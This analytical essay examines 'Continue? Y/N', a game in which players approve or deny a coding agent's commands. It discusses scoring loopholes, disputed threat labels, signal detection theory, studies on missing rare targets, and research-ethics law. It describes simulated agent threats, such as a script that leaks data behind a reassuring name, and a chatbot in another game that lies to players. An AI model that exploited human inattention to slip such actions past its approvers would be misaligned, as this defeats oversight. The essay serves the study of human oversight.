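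Players have nothing real to lose, which is usually a reason to expect more misses. In the bank study, for example, people took less care of an invented doctor's password than of their own. But players should also be more willing to refuse commands, which would reduce misses, because they lose at most some points and a couple of seconds by refusing. At work, denying a command can delay the job and force the developer to find another way to do it.

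All 40,000 runs had all of these features, so comparing runs cannot isolate their effects. Without the clock, the points and the rest, the same people might have missed 20% of the same threats, which would mean the format added about 14 percentage points to reach the observed 33.7%. They might also have missed 60%, which would mean it took away about 26. Comparing fast players with slow ones would not show the format's effect either, because people who play faster may also know the commands better.

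### Refusing everything

When Wauters launched the game on 28 May 2026, a loophole let players earn a perfect record for requests processed and the title "Security-Conscious Engineer" by denying every request as quickly as possible. A notice about over-blocking appeared near the bottom of the screen. One person who had denied every request was surprised to earn a title meant for the rare engineer who reads the commands. Another reported scoring 6,711 with the same strategy, more than twice the score that later put a player in the top 5%.

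Under those rules, the easiest way to win revealed nothing about the player's judgement. Less than seven hours after the launch, Wauters reduced the reward for this strategy and gave it its own, less flattering title. The change clearly improved the game, but runs from before and after it do not measure quite the same thing, so an average of the two would not accurately describe either version.

Including runs from the old version probably changes the published average miss rate only slightly. Suppose one run in ten came from the old version and those runs had a miss rate of only 15%, because more people were refusing everything. The miss rate in the new version would then be 35.8%, about two percentage points above the published average. The effect may be even smaller, because Wauters announced the score distributions within about a minute of announcing the fix. If the August statistics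 start from that point, they contain few runs under the old rules.

Later changes to the commands are harder to dismiss. That same evening, a player pointed out that `npm install`, which the game labelled safe, can alter the file that sets the exact versions of a project's packages and so let in a malicious package. Wauters replaced it with `npm ci`, which installs the versions already listed. Refusals before and after the change therefore apply to different commands.

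The next morning, after another complaint, Wauters agreed to reclassify `npm config set registry https://npm.internal` as a threat. But the August results on scalex.dev still list it as safe and count the 59% of players who blocked it as over-blocking. Either the change never took effect, or Wauters reversed it, or the write-up uses the old label. If the label changed partway through, blocking the command would have counted as an error before the change and as a success afterward. Saving a version number with every run would have made this easy to check and let Wauters report each version separately.

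### The rise at the end of a run

Players missed more threats towards the end of a run, which could be fatigue or a last-minute rush for points. The increase could also appear without any change in behaviour, because Wauters grouped runs by the number of commands completed, and the pause after an error affects that number.

Suppose 100 players each get a threat as their tenth command, and all of them answer it with three seconds left. Thirty miss it, and the pause after a miss leaves them no time for another command. Of the 70 who catch it, 35 answer an eleventh command and 35 run out of time. The ten-command runs therefore include 30 misses and 35 catches, a miss rate of 46% on the last command, although only 30% of all players missed the threat. None of the players with eleven-command runs missed the tenth command.

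An error close to the end makes the run more likely to stop there, so each group's final command will show too many errors. This can explain a jump at the last command or two, but not a rise that starts much earlier. Wauters could remove the distortion by counting everyone who saw a tenth command, whether or not they went on to an eleventh. Quick players would still be overrepresented among the later commands, because slow players never reach them.

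Fatigue seems the least likely of the three explanations, because a typical run is far shorter than the 50 or more prompts it took for the performance of Anthropic's paid testers to decline. The improvement over the first couple of commands is more simply explained by players still learning the controls and what the game counted as a threat.

To help separate fatigue from rushing, a designer could randomly assign players to runs of 30, 60 or 120 seconds. If misses rose in the last ten seconds of runs of every length, rushing would be the cause. If they started to rise after about the same number of commands, regardless of the time left, fatigue would be more likely.

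### Commands with disputed labels

To calculate a miss rate, someone must decide which commands are threats, and players disagreed with many of Wauters's decisions. In most of these disputes, the right answer depends on a fact the player did not have.

| Command | Wauters's label | Players who chose the other answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat ~/.zshrc` | Threat | 45.9% | Whether the settings file contains secret keys |
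| `rm -rf dist/` | Safe | 45% | Which folder the agent is working in |
| `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` | Safe | 43% | Which programs are using the port |
| `npm run analyze` | Threat | 64.7% | The script, which the log displayed |

Several players objected to the label on `cat ~/.zshrc` because they never keep keys in that file, and one publishes theirs online. Others replied that many people do. Both sides are right about their own computers, so neither label fits everyone.

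Players also had reasons for refusing safe commands. One declined commands like `rm -rf` because the path was relative, meaning that it starts from the agent's current folder, and the screen didn't show which folder that was. Another pointed out that the command to free a network port could also close a web browser that had the page open. A third reasonably objected that the only evidence for the command's safety was the agent's own explanation, when the point of the game is not to trust the agent.

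`npm run analyze` is a better test of attention, because the information was on the screen. Most people who approved it probably didn't read past the agent's assurance that the analyser was "already set up in the project scripts". But some may have read the script without understanding it, and others may have taken it for the ordinary usage reports that many programs send to their makers. The game provides no way to distinguish these players, and a better warning would help only some of them.

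A few bad labels would change the average miss rate little, though they could easily change the rate for a whole category. If the game shows all 37 threats equally often, dropping the disputed `cat ~/.zshrc` would lower the average from 33.7% to about 33.4%. Dropping ten threats that players missed as often as that one would lower it to about 29%. One player claimed that about three-quarters of the threats were things nobody would mind leaking, but gave no examples.

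Wauters accepts that several prompts are ambiguous and argues on scalex.dev that the ambiguity is what the game demonstrates, since developers have to make security judgements with incomplete information. One player similarly wrote that the game's point is stronger if the safety of a command is subtle and disputed. This defence works well for scripts, since a developer who sees `npm run build` at work also has to look elsewhere to find out what it does.

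It works less well for `cat ~/.zshrc`, because developers at work can know whether their own settings file contains keys. Players don't have that information, so the game creates part of the ambiguity. If the prompts caused some of the misses, "Humans missed 1 in 3 threats" is the wrong title for the results.

Two changes would make the labels easier to defend. The opening screen could describe the player's imaginary computer, including where its keys are and which programs are running, so that each command had a right answer. Several experienced developers could also label every command independently, seeing only what players see. If they disagreed about a command, the designer could leave it out of the miss rate and report the disagreement separately, which would also be better evidence for Wauters's point about ambiguity.

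### Changing one feature at a time

A designer could test how each feature affects decisions by randomly assigning new players to the standard game or to a version that changes only that feature.

| Feature | Single change | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Twelve commands with no time limit | How many misses are due to hurry |
| Points | Double the penalty for approving a threat | How far the miss rate depends on the scoring |
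| Pause | Show the error message without stopping play | Whether the lost seconds make players more careful |
| Feedback | Reveal all errors after the last command | Whether players learn the labels as they go |
| Log | Print the script inside the permission prompt | Whether people miss `npm run analyze` because they skip the log |

If a game pauses after every error, players can infer that they made one even without a message, so a version without feedback can't have these pauses either. The fair comparison for that version is one that shows messages but doesn't stop play, since the two differ only in the feedback.

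If 40,000 first-time players were divided equally among these five versions and the standard game, each would have more than 6,000 runs, enough to distinguish differences of about two percentage points in the miss rate from chance. The designer should also report over-blocking for each version, because a change that simply makes people refuse more will reduce misses without improving their judgement.

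Testing the effect of real losses would cost more, so the study would have to be smaller. Researchers could give every participant US$10 and, for a random half, deduct a dollar for each threat they approve and a smaller amount for each safe command they refuse. Losing a few dollars is much less serious than losing a production database, so a small difference between the two groups would not prove that stakes are unimportant.

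The method of de Quidt and colleagues would work for measuring the demand effect. Half of the players would read that the designer expects people who see this message to approve more threats than they normally would, and the other half would read that the designer expects them to approve fewer. If the two groups' miss rates differed by only a couple of percentage points, the hints in the launch post would be a minor worry. The messages would also be honest, because the designer would expect each one to push people in the direction it describes.

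However, new players would have to come from somewhere other than the launch post, because Wauters has since added the main results to it, which reveal that `npm run analyze` is a threat. The post asks people to play before reading on, but anyone who reads it all first will know one of the answers.

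## What changes when threats are rare

None of those versions would change how often threats appear, and threats are presumably far rarer at work than in the game. Psychologists have found with X-ray images, mammograms and email that people tend to miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare. Rarity may help explain why players caught 66.3% of threats while Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6%.

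### Sensitivity and criterion

A person's miss rate depends on how well they can tell threats from safe requests and on how readily they deny requests in general. Signal detection theory separates these two influences. It assumes that each request gives the person an impression of danger that can be placed on a scale. Threats usually give stronger impressions than safe requests, but impressions vary within each group, so the two bell-shaped curves overlap. The person denies any request whose impression is above a cut-off, called the criterion. With a higher criterion, the person denies fewer safe requests but misses more threats.

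Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the middles of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the usual formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of threats that the person denies, and the false-alarm rate is the over-blocking rate. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

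The formula works because the criterion cancels out. If the average safe request is at 0 on the scale, the average threat at d′ and the criterion at c, then the share of safe requests above the criterion has a z of −c, and the share of threats above it has a z of d′ − c. Subtracting the first z from the second leaves d′.

Players of "Continue? Y/N" caught 66.3% of threats, and z(66.3%) is 0.42. Wauters has not published an overall over-blocking rate, but if it was 25%, for which z is −0.67, d′ would be about 1.1. With the same d′ and a stricter criterion, a person might catch only 13.6% of threats, as the testers did. Since z(13.6%) is −1.10, the z of that person's over-blocking rate would be about −2.19, which corresponds to a rate of 1.4%.

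| | Criterion in the game | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 66.3% | 13.6% |
| Safe requests refused | 25% (assumed) | 1.4% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |

One level of skill could therefore produce both results, but the example doesn't show that it did, because the people, tasks and threats also differed. The example also assumes that players refused 25% of safe commands. If they refused 15%, d′ would be about 1.5, and if they refused 35%, it would be about 0.8. Either figure is probably a little low for a typical player, because averaging people who approve everything with people who block everything makes the group look less discerning than its members.

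If the testers mostly didn't read the prompts, on the other hand, their d′ was close to zero and they refused threats and safe commands about equally often. Anthropic could distinguish the two explanations by checking what share of safe prompts the same testers refused. A share near 1.4% would suggest they were about as skilled as the players but less inclined to refuse, while a share near 13.6% would suggest they couldn't tell threats from safe commands or didn't read the prompts.

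The only published indication comes from ordinary use, where Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts. If nearly all prompts are for safe commands, users refuse far fewer than 25% of safe commands. A person with a d′ of 1.1 who refused 3% of safe commands would catch about 22% of threats. These figures are only a rough guide because many of the rejections are probably corrections to the agent's work.

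### When some threats are harder than others

The formula assumes that impressions of threats vary as much as impressions of safe requests. Sterchi and colleagues tested this assumption by having 31 professional airport screeners judge 128 X-ray images of baggage, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners were told to decide normally in one condition and to call for a bag search more readily in the other. Sensitivity, measured by d′, fell in the second condition, although the instruction should have changed only the criterion. A version of the measure that allows impressions of threats to vary more than impressions of harmless bags stayed constant. The results of a second experiment, with 124 officers, also supported that version.

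One likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which widens the curve for threats. Commands also vary in how hard they are to spot, and players missed `npm run analyze` far more often than `rm -rf /`.

This matters a good deal for the worked example. In the version that fitted the screeners, the standard deviation for harmless bags was 0.6 times that for bags with a prohibited item. If commands follow the same pattern, someone with the players' skill who caught 13.6% of threats would refuse only about 0.07% of safe commands, or one in 1,500. Someone equally skilled who refused 1.4% of safe commands would catch about 31% of threats. A stricter criterion could explain the testers' result only if they almost never refused a safe command. It is therefore more likely that they were also worse than the players at telling threats from safe commands, whether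 from inattention or ignorance.

### What a denial is worth

Rarity also changes how often a denial is right, even if the person behaves the same way. At the game's base rate, 340 of every 1,000 requests are threats. A person with the game's catch rate and the assumed over-blocking rate denies 225 of those threats and 165 safe requests, so about 58% of the denials are right.

If one request in 1,000 is a threat, the same person still denies about 250 of every 1,000 requests, but only about one denial in 380 blocks a threat. At the stricter criterion, one denial in 105 does. A developer who behaved like a player would interrupt the agent often, and almost none of those interruptions would stop anything harmful.

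So it can be reasonable to deny requests less readily at work than in the game. How much less depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the players' criterion, a borderline request is about 1.15 times as likely to come from a threat as from a safe request, if the two are equally common. If only one request in 1,000 is a threat, the chance that a borderline request is a threat is about 0.115%. Denying it is then worthwhile only if missing a threat does at least 870 times as much harm as denying a safe request. If a wrongly denied request wastes a minute, a missed threat would have to waste more than 14 hours. At the stricter criterion, it would have to do about 165 times as much harm, which is two and three-quarter hours.

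Restoring a deleted folder from a backup may well take less than 14 hours, and a developer who approves such commands with little scrutiny isn't necessarily careless. Leaked keys to a company's cloud account could easily do far more harm than the loss of 14 hours, and a developer who weighs the consequences would want to deny requests that could leak them about as readily as the players did, or more readily.

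### Experiments on rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like the images that baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, thought that many people who miss a rare target have seen it but have already pressed the key for "no". They asked 20 people to look for tools in 1,400 pictures each, and let half of them press another key to correct their previous answer. The ten who could not correct themselves missed 10% of tools when 50% of the pictures had one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. The ten who could missed 4%, 10% and 10%.

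Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not raise the miss rate when people can take back an answer. That may be too strong, because with only ten people in the group, a real rise from 4% to 10% could go undetected. Later researchers have also struggled to eliminate the effect of rarity on misses, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as particularly stubborn. But the experiment suggests a simple change to approval prompts. A coding agent could wait a second or two after each approval before running the command, so that a user who pressed Y out of habit had time to stop it.

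The researchers told the people in this experiment that tools would be rare and warned them not to fall into answering "no" automatically. Those without a correction key still missed 31% of them. Players who expect a few threats among hundreds of harmless commands might also miss many of the threats, even if they are warned.

Fleck and Mitroff also reported false alarms, which makes it possible to separate sensitivity from criterion. Among people who could not correct themselves, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06% as tools became rarer. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three frequencies. This suggests that people became less ready to report a tool, not worse at telling tools from other objects. The lowest rate represents only about six false alarms, though, so the match in d′ is partly luck.

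Rarity seems to affect experts as well. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), 14 radiologists read 100 test mammograms mixed into their ordinary work at a hospital over nine months. Half of the test mammograms showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms in the screening programme showed it. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test mammograms in a laboratory, where the cancer rate was 50%.

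The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%, compared with 27% in the laboratory), although that difference could be due to chance.

This is unusually good evidence, because the images were identical and the clinical readings were part of the radiologists' real job. But a clinic differs from a laboratory in ways other than how rare cancer is, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Evans and colleagues explain that isolating it is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and nobody could read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory just to encounter a few cancers. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result,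 because the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real.

The simple formula gives a d′ of 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With so few cancers, that gap could be chance, but it could also mean that rarity changes more than the criterion. In the review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe calls changes in the criterion an important part of the effect, "though not the whole story".

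In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause, attributing most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They tested 60 people from the general public with targets in either 10% or 50% of the displays. If they are right, making threats rare in a 60-second game would not reproduce what happens at work, because players would have little time to get bored.

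Wolfe and three colleagues studied newly trained airport screeners in 2013 and found, according to Wolfe's review, that they also missed more targets when targets were rare. The study gave some support to a remedy, a burst of practice in which targets are common and people learn after each answer whether they were right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this was the only one of seven earlier laboratory interventions that helped people find rare targets. Making people slow down did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The practice also increased false alarms, so it may mainly have made people more willing to report a target.

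"Continue? Y/N" closely resembles that burst of practice, because a third of its commands are dangerous and players get immediate feedback on errors. Playing it before work might make a developer deny commands more readily for a while. If so, the game would temporarily improve the behaviour it is meant to measure.

An experiment on email used the task most like an approval decision. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and they were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. At that rate each person saw only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence about groups than about individuals.

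Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. Automated checks on coding agents could have the same effect. If auto mode stopped nine in ten threats and passed everything else to a person, that person would see far fewer threats and would probably miss a larger share of them. The filter and the person together could still be safer than the person alone, but estimating their safety from the person's miss rate without the filter would overstate it.

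### Airport Scanner

Rare events take a long time to study in a laboratory because participants spend most of their time on pictures with nothing to find. A popular game can avoid this problem. In Airport Scanner, a phone game by Kedlin, the player watches bags move through a simulated X-ray machine and taps on anything prohibited. *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information* explains that players earn bonus points for swiping harmless bags through quickly and get feedback after every bag. In those respects, Airport Scanner is quite similar to "Continue? Y/N".

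For *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs used the game's records to compare how often each of 78 prohibited items appeared with how often players found it. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players found it 92% of the time.

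The relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold fall in an item's frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for about 92% of the differences in detection between items. Part of this effect may have arisen because players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

However, half of the bags in the study contained a prohibited item, so players had no reason to get used to waving bags through, even though particular items were rare. The result suggests that a developer who often catches an agent deleting the wrong folder may still miss one stealing a password in an unusual way. It does not show what happens when nearly every request is safe.

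The amount of play made the study possible. Medical Xpress reports 20 million bags, whereas *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports about 200 million. Even among 20 million bags, an item found in one out of 10,000 would appear 2,000 times. *Enhancing Human Performance at the Airport Security Checkpoint* (Kudrick and Speed, 2015) reports that the game had 8.8 million installs and 2.46 billion recorded bags by September 2015. That is about 280 bags per install, compared with about ten commands in a run of "Continue? Y/N".

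### What a realistic oversight game would need

Suppose Wauters reduced the share of threats to one in 1,000 and changed nothing else. The 409,000 decisions would include about 409 threats instead of roughly 139,000. If those were spread across many players, they would be enough to estimate the overall miss rate to within about five percentage points. But each of the 37 kinds of threat would appear only about 11 times, far too few to rank them by miss rate. Estimating the miss rate for every kind to within five points would take about 380 appearances each, or 14 million decisions in all. That is 35 times what the game collected, though less than 1% of what Airport Scanner collected.

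Recruiting more players would not remove the need for a long game. If one command in 1,000 were a threat, 99% of players would see no threat in a run of ten commands, and the rest would see one before they had time to get used to approving everything. At six seconds a command, it would take a player 100 minutes on average to see one threat, which would be very tedious. Kudrick and Speed describe a study in which 187 airport security officers searched an average of 467 bags each in two hours without a break. If one bag in 1,000 had contained a threat, most of the officers would have finished without seeing any.

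A more practical version would give each player 200 commands, which takes about 20 minutes, and place one chosen threat near the end. To measure the effect of rarity, the designer could randomly assign players to two groups. Both would see the same threat as command 180, but a third of the earlier commands would be threats for one group and none would be for the other. About 400 players in each group would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference in the miss rate, and about 1,500 to detect a five-point difference.

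Many more people would have to start the game. Only 10% of So Long Sucker sessions ended in a completed game, and at that rate 3,000 finished runs would require 30,000 starts. "Continue? Y/N" had more than 40,000 runs, so a popular game could reach that number. Uneven dropout is a greater problem. People would leave the version without early threats sooner because it is duller. Those who stayed to command 180 might be unusually patient, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Placing the threat at a random point between commands 20 and 180 would at least provide data on some of the people who leave early. Paying people to finish would help more, but it would sacrifice much of the low cost that makes a public game attractive.

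The scoring would have to change too. With one threat in 200 commands and equal penalties for both kinds of error, a player could approve everything without reading and be right 99.5% of the time. This would be the reverse of the loophole from the game's first day. To make reading worthwhile, the designer would have to penalize a missed threat far more than a blocked safe command, perhaps by ending the run.

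## Whether a player is a research subject

The length of a game hardly matters in law, although a designer who wants 20 minutes of people's time and thousands of finished runs looks much more like a researcher than someone who posts a one-minute game on a blog. Whether US rules apply depends on what the maker is trying to learn, how the maker gets the data and who funds or regulates the work. For EU rules, it depends mainly on whether anyone could identify the players.

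### The Common Rule

The main US rules on research with people are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. They rely on informed consent and on institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that review studies before they start. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) dates the rules to 1991 and a major revision to 2017.

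The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition doesn't mention universities or journals, so the remark on scalex.dev that "Continue? Y/N" is not an academic study doesn't settle whether it is research. The purpose matters more. In *Do you need permission from the government to do independent research?* (2025), the blogger Dynomight gives the example of a teacher trying out a cognitive bias on a class, which is teaching if the aim is to show students the bias and research if the aim is to find out whether the bias is real.

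"Continue? Y/N" may have become research partway through. Collecting the statistics that Wauters added after the launch was probably not research if their only purpose was to show players how they ranked. But by August, Wauters was using them to argue that people overlook attacks hidden behind familiar script names, which is a conclusion about people in general. The definition excludes journalism only when it focuses on the particular individuals whose information it collects, and an average over 40,000 runs doesn't focus on particular individuals.

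A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses or analyses it. They are also a human subject if a researcher obtains or uses private information that identifies them, such as a medical record. Only the second case requires identifying information, so someone who interacts with players in order to study them can make them human subjects without learning their names.

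Wauters never met the players, but collecting their replies through the game may still count as interaction. SACHRP, an advisory committee to the department, advises treating online surveys as interaction even if software collects the answers and the researcher reads them later (*Considerations and Recommendations concerning Internet Research and Human Subjects Research Regulations*, 2013). The advice isn't binding, but a game that displays a command and stores the reply works in much the same way as a survey.

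A review board may not count a project as human research if the researchers receive only totals. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes a project that ran advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta gave the researchers no data on individuals, and the review board at the University of California, Davis, decided that the project was not human research. Researchers whose oversight game keeps a record of every run could not make that argument. Wauters could have stored only running totals, but could not then have gone back and removed the players who blocked everything.

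Even if players are human subjects by this definition, the Common Rule may not bind the game's maker. *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020) distinguishes several meanings of the claim that the rule "applies". The legal obligation covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It normally doesn't cover a hobbyist with no federal money or a company paying for its own study.

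University researchers have less freedom. Dynomight checked the policies of several American institutions, including MIT and the University of Michigan, and found that they required review of all research with human subjects, whoever paid for it. Many journals also ask for ethics committee approval, so a hobbyist might have trouble publishing the results in one later.

Some states have their own laws on research with people. Dynomight reads New York's as banning independent research of this kind, because it requires anyone doing such research to affiliate with an institution that has a review committee. That reading may be wrong, and Dynomight estimates a 40% chance that the post contains a significant error. New York's law concerns physical or psychological interventions on the subject's body, and clicking "deny" in a browser probably doesn't count as one.

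### The exemption for online games

The Common Rule exempts some research that uses "benign behavioral interventions", and it lists having people play an online game as an example. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Participants must be adults who agree beforehand to both the intervention and the data collection. The researcher must also protect their privacy, for instance by recording answers so that participants can't readily be identified.

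In guidance on this exemption, published by HHS (2017), SACHRP interprets most of these conditions leniently. It accepts boredom and the stress of a timed task. Agreement has to be meaningful but doesn't require a consent form. People who know that a computer task will collect research data and choose to complete it may count as having agreed.

The committee is stricter about humiliation. It would exempt an anonymous study that times students on a word puzzle with no solution, if they had agreed to take part. It would not exempt a study in which a simulated dating app rejects every student, even if the students had agreed to let the researchers hide some of the study's aims. Giving someone the title "Human Bottleneck" is very mild by comparison.

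Public games are more likely to fail the exemption's requirements on age and agreement. Wauters's posts mention neither an age check nor a notice about research. The exemption would not cover any RogueAI sessions played by children.

A researcher also loses the exemption by misleading participants about the nature or purpose of the research, unless the participants agreed in advance to be unaware of it or misled about it. RogueAI's lying chatbot does not break this rule, because players know from the start that one of the chatbots may lie. A maker who presented a game as just entertainment while secretly using it to study carelessness probably would break it.

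A separate exemption covers research that consists only of certain tests, surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour. It has similar privacy conditions but does not require people to agree beforehand. A maker could argue that a simple oversight game is a cognitive test. The argument gets weaker if the maker gives a clock to only some players, chosen at random, because changing people's surroundings for research is an intervention. A maker who randomises to get a better experiment may therefore have to tell players about the research.

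Researchers should not decide for themselves that a game is exempt. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) write in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that a review board must certify the exemption. Dynomight thinks an institution could in theory let its researchers decide, but says practically none do. A game that does not qualify can still go ahead after a fuller review. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it.

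### Play logs under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. It applies to hobbyists as well as universities. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but a game open to the whole internet does not qualify. The regulation can also apply to a maker outside the EU who offers a game to people there.

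The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, such as a list of approvals and denials that nobody can connect to a person. But web servers often record IP addresses too. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that an IP address can be personal data if the website's operator has a legal way to have the visitor identified. A random code used to tell first runs from replays may also be personal data, since its purpose is to recognise a returning player's browser. Storing the code on the player's device generally requires consent under the EU's separate rules on cookies.

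A game can therefore fall under the US Common Rule but not the EU's GDPR, or the reverse. If a researcher studies how people play but stores nothing that could identify them, the players may be human subjects under the Common Rule while their logs fall outside the GDPR. If a company logs IP addresses only to fix bugs, the GDPR applies even though nobody is doing research.

Anyone who handles personal data needs one of six legal bases, three of which could suit a game. The maker can ask for consent, which players can later withdraw. A hobbyist or company can rely on a legitimate interest if the players' interests don't outweigh it. Players can then object. A public university will often rely on its public task of doing research. Whichever basis applies, the maker must normally tell players what data the game collects and why.

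Consent under the GDPR is also different from consent to take part in a study. A university may have a lawful basis other than consent for storing players' answers, but its ethics committee may still want players to agree to the research.

When an online service offered directly to children relies on consent as its legal basis, a parent must give or authorise consent for anyone under 16. Member states can lower that age to as little as 13, and Italy has chosen 14. This rule doesn't apply to a game that relies on another legal basis, but its operator must still take children's interests into account.

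The GDPR restricts research less than many other uses of data. With safeguards such as replacing names with codes, a researcher can reuse personal data collected for a different purpose. This could help a maker who recorded scores for a leaderboard and later decided to study them, although the maker would normally have to tell players about the new purpose first. It is less clear whether a hobbyist's project counts as research. The regulation covers privately funded research. But under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent, a research project should follow the methods and ethical standards of its field, so calling a game "not an academic study" would not help its maker qualify.

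### The Facebook study

Sometimes a company collects the data and university researchers help turn them into a paper. The best-known example is the 2014 Facebook study that Meyer defended. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed it with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University at the time.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed of 689,003 people who used the site in English. The News Feed is the selection of friends' posts that users see when they open the site. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out. For two control groups, Facebook left out posts at random. Everyone could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

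People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which Facebook could detect only because each group had about 155,000 people. The average user therefore suffered very little, although an average can't show whether a few people were badly affected.

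The three researchers wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, and that this constituted informed consent. This argument is weak because someone who accepts a general policy to talk to friends does not learn that an experiment will take place and cannot decline it. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* lists the reliance on these terms as one of the two main objections to the study, along with the lack of meaningful ethical review by a third party.

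Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. According to Retraction Watch, Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, told The Atlantic she understood that the university had approved the use of a "pre-existing dataset". Using existing data is a normal reason for a light review, but it is a poor justification here because the paper lists all three authors as having designed the research, which suggests that the two from Cornell were involved before the data existed.

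The journal responded in July 2014 with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using them. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

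The law professor James Grimmelmann thought Facebook was legally required to follow the Common Rule, because a Maryland law extends it to all research in that state. Facebook denied that the law applied to its work, and Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) agreed. If Grimmelmann was right, a hobbyist whose game attracted players in Maryland could have a similar obligation.

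Players of an oversight game are in a better position than the Facebook users in the News Feed study, because they choose to open the game and can see from their score that their answers are being evaluated. But they can't tell from a score that someone plans to publish findings about how people approve commands. A mention of "research" in the terms of service would be no better as consent for a game than it was for the News Feed study.

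### Data from players and data about them

Machine-learning researchers often pay people online to label data or write examples. Kaushik and colleagues ask when these crowdworkers are human subjects. Few researchers seem to have considered the question. Of 703 papers that used crowdwork at leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned ethics board review or an exemption from it.

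Kaushik and colleagues base their answer on the word "about" in the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. A worker who marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence provides information about language, but not about the worker in any important sense. If researchers instead give two groups of workers different instructions and compare how well each group writes questions, the data are about the workers, who are therefore human subjects.

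Their main argument is that the same task should have the same status whoever does it. Researchers sometimes do the labelling themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them subjects of their own study, so paid labellers aren't subjects either. Otherwise, any member of a research team who gave a colleague useful information would be a human subject, which would be absurd. Not every review board reads the rule this way. Loyola University's guidance appears to count any published research that gathers data by interacting with people as human subjects research, whatever the data are about.

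By the symmetry test, players of "Continue? Y/N" are much closer to participants in a psychology experiment than to labellers. Wauters could have answered all 409,000 prompts alone, but the answers would have been useless because Wauters already knew which commands were threats. The data are useful only as evidence of how other people decide.

RogueAI produced data about both its players and its chatbots. Players caught the liar 56.6% of the time, and the deceptive chatbot hedged more often. For the second finding, the players' questions served only to get the chatbot to talk. If the Trieste group had published only the language analysis, Kaushik and colleagues would have had a good case that the players were not subjects.

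The same records can serve either purpose, which creates a loophole. Suppose a company releases a game to collect approvals and denials for training an automated safety check. It publishes the records without names, and a university team later uses them to study what makes people careless. The company uses data only from the players, and the university team never interacts with them or sees anything that identifies them. It's possible that neither study would need review, although a single university team doing the same work would need it.

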